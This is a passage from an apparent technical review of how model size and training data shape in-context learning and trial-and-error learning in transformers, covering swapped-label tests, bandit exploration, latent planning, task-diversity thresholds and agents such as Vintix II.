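| GPT-J | 6 billion | 825 GB of English text, including some code | did not learn |
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 159 GB of open-source code | did not learn |
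| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 180 billion tokens, mostly English | did not learn |
| Codex, smaller version | not public | GitHub code | learned inconsistently |
| Codex, larger version | not public | 179 GB of GitHub code | learned consistently |

The paper reports that the smaller models performed much worse than the larger Codex on every task except Chain, the simplest.

The models differ in training data as well as size. The prompts were Python code, which favours models trained on code, and the only such model outside the Codex family was also one of the smallest. OPT-30B is five times the size of GPT-J and did no better, but it was trained mostly on English. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of size, though they think it played some part.

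It is unclear which model performed best. The paper's introduction names code-davinci-001, the results section names code-davinci-002, and the slides name code-cushman-002. The paper also lists Codex at 185 billion parameters on the grounds that it derives from GPT-3, but GPT-3's size is usually given as 175 billion, and OpenAI did not publish the size of either Codex version.

A modest, gradual improvement in each prediction could turn an agent that rarely learns into one that learns reliably. A three-step rollout on Chain takes up to 12 queries. If each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 28% of 12-query rollouts are free of errors. At 98% accuracy, 78% are.

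### Labels that contradict their meaning

A better-controlled comparison uses PaLM, a family of Google language models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tests PaLM and several other model families on classification tasks with the labels swapped. For example, the prompt might label every favourable film review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The researchers scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would drop towards 0%.

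Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of PaLM models fell as low as 31%, and that of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. As with learning from rewards, the model has to let evidence in the context override a habit from training. But this task is easier than learning from rewards because labels give the model the answer instead of only rating one, as rewards do.

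Size alone was not enough. Performance fell only to the level of guessing for the largest GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, and for versions of PaLM that Google had further trained to follow instructions, including the largest.

Some of the changes looked abrupt. When Wei and colleagues used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", the two smaller PaLM models were at chance on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the largest was well above it. On detecting hate speech, the jump came between the two smaller models. The confusion over Codex matters because, on both tasks, code-davinci-001 was near chance and code-davinci-002 scored above 80%.

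*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found a gradual change in four Qwen3 models. The paper measures a model's preference for one label over another as the difference in their log-probabilities, and divides this preference into the effect of the examples and the effect of the words' meanings. The two effects add up when the labels are normal but oppose each other when the labels are swapped, so the preference for the swapped label is the effect of the examples minus the effect of the meanings.

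| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Pull of the word meanings | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Preference for the swapped label | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

If a model had to choose between the two labels, these preferences would give the swapped label a probability of 49% in the smallest model and 74% in the largest. Both influences grow steadily with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster and overtakes the other. Accuracy depends only on which label is more probable, so it can change suddenly where the two influences cross, even though nothing changes suddenly inside the network.

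Gao and Gao also removed attention heads one at a time to find heads that suppress the meanings of the words. The combined effect of these heads rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the preference for the swapped label rose along with it. With only four models, this suggests but doesn't prove that the heads cause the trend.

The size at which models begin to follow swapped labels varies. Qwen3 8B follows them on average, while the PaLM model of about the same size hardly responded to them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot follow swapped labels, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.2 billion parameters can, although the smallest ones it tested were not pure transformers. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), which repeated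 the test on further model families, found that the ability also has a drawback, because mislabelled examples mislead larger models more easily.

### Using attempts and using their rewards

These findings weaken the argument that rewards in a prompt matter little. Kwon and colleagues compared rewards to the labels in ordinary in-context learning, which earlier work had found to matter little. But labels matter more to large models, so rewards might too.

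Kwon and colleagues' own figures do not show that the use of rewards grows with model size. In their experiment with a fixed record of past attempts, the record helped two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3 to 5 of 30 HumanEval+ problems and GPT-5-mini on 23. But they counted at most two reward-sensitive problems per collection for any model. Ties made this count unreliable, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5-mini, so the effect of size on the use of rewards in such tasks remains essentially unmeasured.

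Size had a clear effect in bandit tasks, where models have less information to use besides their history. The smallest Gemma 2 model nearly always chose the most frequent arm in its history, while the largest rarely did and favoured the arm with the best rewards. Larger models therefore seem to make better use of past attempts.

### Predicting one step and judging what is reachable

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities behind 1,040 planning questions. They tested Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and smaller ranges of two other families. The model that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gave each question a difficulty on both, b₁ and b₂:

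P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the second probability for a question is 0.1, the chance of a correct answer is at most 10%, however good the model is at the first ability.

With model size and with written reasoning, models got better at identifying which actions are possible now, what each would change and whether a given plan works. They barely improved at judging whether a situation can ever arise and which facts every successful plan must bring about at some point. Tools for recording visited states and dead ends did not help much either, and seven of eight models scored no higher with them than with ordinary reasoning.

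A larger model in this range should therefore be a better simulator for an outer program, which needs one correct step at a time, but it may not be a better planner on its own. However, even the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model got almost none of the hardest questions of the second kind right, so the results could hide some improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on large new planning problems also shows that the limit does not hold for all models.

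Newer models don't always make more accurate predictions in text environments. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini predicted 45.2% of next states exactly without any examples, while GPT-5 predicted only 35.1%. With three examples, GPT-5 rose to 67.1% and GPT-4o-mini to 63.8%. Without examples, GPT-5 probably lost many points because its wording differed from the environment's. For models trained as simulators, they report that accuracy rises predictably with model size and the amount of data.

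### Planning a word ahead

Internal planning also seems to increase with model size, at least over very short distances. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate a word such as "accountant".

The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. In a similar task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which shows that they do not simply lack the answer.

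Hanna and Ameisen then searched the models for features that represent the coming word. Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features did not help. The medium-sized models therefore have the mechanism, but it is often too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a". The swapped-label experiments show a similar gradual shift, in which a growing influence eventually outweighs an existing tendency.

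Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the future word. In rhyming couplets, the larger models showed forward planning but little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features switched the final rhyme to the intended sound about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

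In ordinary prose, activating a feature for a word such as "night" sometimes led the larger models to write a whole phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn backward planning late because it is demanding and ordinary training does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the correct word anyway, and the model continues from there.

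None of these tasks shows a model comparing the consequences of different actions, so they are weak evidence of the kind of planning that matters for reinforcement learning. Evidence from probes is weaker still. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict properties of a response before the model wrote it. The probes also did better on larger models within each of four model families, but this pattern disappeared when models from different families were compared.

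### Exploration

In the tests on Gemma 2, larger models did not always explore more. With ten arms, the two larger models tried more arms than the smallest did, but increasing the size from 9 to 27 billion parameters made no difference. Schmied and colleagues found that the largest models tried only 45% of the arms when there were twenty.

Misleading names can stop a model from exploring at all. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models over ten turns with three arms that had fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one condition, the best arm was named "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". The table gives the regret when the arms stood for clothing recommendations, on a scale where 1 means choosing the worst arm every time. UCB, which tries each arm once and then keeps choosing the best, scores 0.15.

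| Model | Misleading names | With a warning and an instruction to explore |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.22 | 0.23 |

OLMo did not try another arm in any of its ten runs. Together, the warning and the instruction removed most of the difference between the models, so OLMo and Qwen could explore but did not by default. Misleading names also affected Gemini, whose regret rose to 0.56 when the names were real kinds of clothing that suited the customer badly. Google has not published Gemini's size, so its better results cannot be credited to scale.

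### Size or training to reason

A stronger model doesn't help every method. Posterior sampling failed on the three-state RiverSwim task with GPT-4o but worked with o1-mini. The same change of model made little difference to Reflexion, and it worsened the performance of Monea and colleagues' method, which shows the model its full history.

Arumugam and Griffiths suspect that a long list of examples from a river with random currents fits badly with the way o1-mini reasons, but they did not test this. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that posterior sampling has the model calculate the best action under a specific hypothesis, and careful reasoning can improve that calculation. Reflexion had failed because the agent stopped trying to swim upstream after a few bad attempts, and better calculation alone does not give an agent a reason to persist.

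Training to reason is a more likely cause of the improvement than size. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, but it offered o1-mini as the small version of its first reasoning model. Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within the same model give better evidence. Without written reasoning, all three Gemma 2 models explored equally little, so size made a difference only when the models reasoned. The largest model tried fewer arms without reasoning than the smallest did with it. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.6 Sol was about three times as accurate at predicting what programs would do as it was with reasoning off.

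No one has measured how size affects any of these abilities in current frontier models, because their developers do not publish parameter counts and change many things between versions. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, but the models that achieved them differ in training and, presumably, in size. GPT-6 Astra's score also rose sharply, with no change to the model, when its earlier reasoning was kept between actions.

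## How the ability depends on training data

A network that trains on a fixed set of tasks can reduce its errors by storing the solutions in its weights or by learning to work out each solution from the context. Stored solutions help little on a new task. The clearest experiments on what determines which method a network learns involve labelling images and fitting lines, with no actions or rewards, but a network could also learn either method when it trains on navigating dark rooms or controlling robots.

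### Bursts and rare classes

Ordinary language models are not trained specifically to learn from context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for the cause of this ability in the training data. Words in natural text come in bursts, so an unusual name that appears once on a page will probably appear again soon. A few words are also very common, and most are rare.

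One experiment tested whether such properties matter using images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence showed eight images with their labels, and a transformer had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find a match and copy its label. The other sequences used randomly chosen characters.

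The test used two characters that had not appeared in training and labelled them 0 and 1 at random, so the network could get the labels only from the context. The network did better when more of the training sequences were bursty. It also improved as the number of characters in training rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a total reached by rotating and flipping the images. The ability required both bursty sequences and many characters. With more characters, each one appears less often and the network memorises more slowly, but a rule for copying labels works for all of them. Greater variation in how people drew a character also helped, apparently because it hindered memorising more than matching.

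Networks rarely both memorised characters and learned new ones from context. A network did both when trained on skewed data, in which a character's frequency was proportional to 1/rank^α. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Many natural languages have roughly this skew. The network memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on any of this data. RL² did get a recurrent network to learn from context, but its training directly rewarded this.

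### The number of training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, w. The transformer received up to 16 inputs x with outputs y = w · x plus noise, and predicted the output for the next input. Training reused a fixed set of tasks with new inputs each time.

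For this problem, it is possible to write down the best predictor for the training tasks. It averages their weights, giving each task i an importance proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples in the context and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which fits weights to the examples and shrinks them slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

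Suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks had weights of −1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. The context contains two examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 1. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to 2, the closer of the two training weights, and predicts 6 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 2/(2 + 0.25) = 0.89 and predicts 2.67 for the same input, which is closer to the correct answer of 3 if the true weight is 1.

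The memorising predictor achieves the lowest possible training loss, so a transformer that generalises has not fully minimised that loss. The same is true of Decision-Pretrained Transformers, for which the predictor with the lowest training loss would treat any new task as a mixture of the training tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. With more, it increasingly outperformed that predictor on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), because that is where training on more examples of each task stopped pushing the transformer towards memorising and started pushing it towards ridge regression.

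A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Increasing the number of weights per task from 8 to 32 raised the threshold only about fourfold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. The transformer therefore cannot be succeeding just because its training tasks cover that space. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes how Goddard and colleagues later mapped the same transition under a wider range of conditions.

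The new tasks in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The transformer had learned a procedure for linear regression, which is much narrower than a general ability to learn. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diverse training can also help models succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training, though the problems it studies are also simplified.

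The number of tasks may matter only indirectly. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analysed kernel regression, a method whose features are fixed before training. As the amount of data grows, it learns first the average of the training tasks, then an approximation of ridge regression, and finally the finer details that distinguish the training tasks. On this account, a model that generalises has not yet learned enough of those details to memorise the training tasks.

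They then trained transformers on the eight-weight problem with only 256 tasks, far below the threshold Raventós and colleagues had found. All the task sets had the same average and spread. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer first generalised and then began to memorise. When the researchers chose tasks whose kurtosis matched that of the full distribution, the transformer generalised throughout training. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur. A large random sample resembles the full distribution more closely than a small one, which may be why more tasks normally help.

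Which tasks are in the training set can also matter more than how many there are. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on operations with whole numbers, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of subtracting 1. Models first trained on eight tasks that included adding 1 reached 72% accuracy, compared with 17% without that related task. Models trained on sixteen tasks, including the original eight, reached 21%, or 36% with twice as much training. This was in-weights learning, and results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that the number of tasks can be a poor measure of useful variety.

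### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models for up to 50 million steps on only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. This was surprising because copying labels from the context was enough to solve every training sequence.

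Deeper networks did not reliably keep the ability for longer. Training on more characters slowed its decline, moderate skew in the data delayed the decline, and penalising large weights seemed to prevent it. The ability also faded when the researchers replaced the images with groups of token vectors from LLaMA language models.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strategy that replaced in-context learning in a two-layer transformer still used the context. For example, training might always pair character X with label 24 and Y with label 25, and a test sequence might then swap the labels. A network that learns from context would label X as 25. Late in training, the network instead found 24, the label it had memorised for X, next to Y in the context and copied it.

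Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, which copies a label to the output, and differed mainly in what the first layer passed on. In-context learning appears, even though training eventually replaces it, because the slower strategy, as it develops, helps build a component that in-context learning also needs. In-context learning lasted when the query was identical to an image in the context, rather than another drawing of the same character.

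*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes another explanation, that training balances how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. Memorising fits the training tasks better but requires storing all of them, so the model first learns a simpler, general strategy. As data accumulates, fit matters more, and the model eventually switches to memorising. The switch comes later when there are more tasks to store. A formula with three fitted constants predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three different settings.

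*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* suggests when the ability might last. Its transformers predicted sequences generated by random transition rules, and the outcome depended on two thresholds for the number of rules in training. Below the lower threshold, the network memorised the rules before it could learn to generalise fully. Between the two, it generalised for a while and then memorised the rules. Halving the gap between the number of rules and the upper threshold made this period of generalisation last about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, the network appeared to generalise indefinitely, probably because it could not store so many rules.

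In Turnbull and Simon's theory, by contrast, enough data always leads to memorising. The difference may come from capacity, since kernel regression can keep every training example, while a transformer has a fixed number of weights. A finite experiment cannot distinguish a permanent ability from one that would fade much later.

All of these networks made predictions rather than acting in an environment. If the same thing happens to agents, an agent could get worse at learning new tasks while its rewards on its training tasks keep rising, and only regular tests on new tasks would reveal the decline.

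### Hundreds of control tasks

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., ICLR 2026) trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in ten areas, including driving, heating buildings and controlling robot hands. The contexts came from experts with varying amounts of added noise, as in noise distillation. To produce continuous actions, the network starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into an action. This lets it sample one of several good actions instead of outputting their average.

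The researchers held out 46 tasks from training. With 2,500 steps of expert play on a new task in its context, the agent reached 78% to 102% of the expert's score in four areas. Its reported gains in normalised score over its predecessor, Vintix, which used Algorithm Distillation, were 63% on robot-arm tasks, 17% on robot hands and 4% on simulated bodies. But the expert's play shows the agent what to do, so these results measure imitation from context.

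Starting from an empty context is a better test of trial and error. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches the expert.

| Area | How the held-out tasks differed | Scores from an empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | the same tasks with slightly different gravity and a thicker medium | 1.0 on ten, 0.8 on one |
| Industrial control | the same system with a setting of 80–100 instead of 0–75 | 1.0 on all five |
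| Physics puzzles (Kinetix) | new puzzles | 1.0 on one, 0.0 to 0.4 on five |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | new tasks, such as unlocking a door | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Two robot hands (Bi-DexHands) | new tasks, such as opening a door outwards | 0.3, 0.1, −1.0, −1.3 |

The agent did well on familiar tasks with new settings but mostly poorly on new tasks. The high scores may not require much learning, because the agent was already close to the expert in its first episode on the training versions of the MuJoCo tasks, and a robust policy might cope with a 10% change in gravity without adapting. Matching the expert can also be a modest achievement, since the expert's average score with a one-legged hopping robot fell from 3,390 to 2,264 under the altered physics.

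On the robot arm and hands, the agent did better when given expert records, so part of its difficulty was discovering what to do. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that its exploration is limited. The agent also cannot attempt tasks from a new area, because each group of tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions has its own input and output networks. One held-out task for the robot hands had no matching network, so the researchers counted its score as 0.

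The evidence therefore favours a broad family of learned solutions, with some adjustment from context, over a general learning procedure.

### Randomly generated worlds and smaller datasets

Generating tasks at random can produce far more variety than collecting them by hand. Moeini and colleagues cite XLand 2.0, Bauer and colleagues' automatic task generator, as evidence that agents generalise better with larger models, longer training and more diverse experience. Bauer and colleagues also shortened training by favouring tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability. New tasks from a generator like this can look very different from the training tasks but still follow the same basic rules.

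Small random tasks give clearer evidence about what the network learns. Wang and colleagues' network learned the temporal-difference rule from training on varied tasks, whereas Liang and Lai's SARSA network was also given an exact update to imitate.

Other methods add variety to a limited set of tasks. According to Moeini and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues randomly transformed each task's observations and actions. The network then receives the same task in many forms, so it can't rely on recognising particular numbers and has to infer what they mean from the context. This adds less variety than new tasks would, because the underlying goals and dynamics stay the same.

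Zisman and colleagues instead build n-gram induction heads into the transformer, so that it doesn't have to learn from data how to look up what followed earlier occurrences of the last n tokens in the context. Moeini and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the data needed for Algorithm Distillation. The rest of the network still has to learn which retrieved actions are worth repeating.

### Llama on a frozen lake

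Fine-tuning can start from a language model that already learns from context. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game where the player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The model saw the number of its current tile but not the map. Training on data from 250 maps taught it to estimate the Q-value of each move from its record of earlier moves and rewards. Unlike in Algorithm Distillation, the episodes for each map were in random order, so the record did not show an agent gradually improving.

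On 50 new maps of the same sizes, three to five tiles on each side, the success rate rose from 10% in early episodes to 90%. The model must have used its record to reach 90%, since it had no other way to know where the holes were. But the low early rate makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the program chose moves at random at first and handed control to the model over 20 episodes. The random moves were there to force exploration, because the model did poorly without it. Most of the model's remaining failures came from walking in loops without exploring the whole map.

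The model still improved on maps six or seven tiles wide and high, but less. These maps require longer routes, though the game, controls and goal are the same. In another test, the context contained two paths that crossed, and the model had to start on one and switch to the other. It reached the goal on all ten maps, so it was not just copying a complete path. These results support the claim that the model has a reusable procedure for finding routes in this game, but not the claim in the paper's title that it is a general problem solver. The procedure could use learned Q-values without looking ahead.

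### Ordinary text and code

Natural text has the properties that Chan and colleagues found helpful, including words that recur in bursts, many rare words, and words whose meaning depends on context. This makes their explanation plausible for language models, but their evidence comes from images. Singh and colleagues used LLaMA token vectors, but this brings the experiments only slightly closer to language because the sequences were still artificial.

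The task thresholds are even harder to apply to text because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. Fading may be a risk for small language models, which developers often train for unusually long because small models are cheaper to run. But text contains a vast number of rare items, and having many rare items slowed fading in the image experiments.

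Bursts also explain learning from examples better than they explain learning from rewards. A model can predict a repeated name by copying it, which requires no information about whether anything succeeded. Some documents record attempts and their outcomes, such as annotated games or discussions of which fix solved a programming problem. Predicting the next attempt in such a document may require using the result of the last one. Training on these documents could explain why Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text, improved by trial and error in the two-step game, but that experiment did not examine which training data was responsible.

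Code is another possible source, because it contains many names that are defined once and reused, as well as explicit rules for how states change. Brooks and colleagues' comparison of five models cannot show whether code teaches a model to learn from rewards, because the models also differed in size and the prompts were code. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without code, or with and without records of failed attempts, and then give them new tasks described in plain words.
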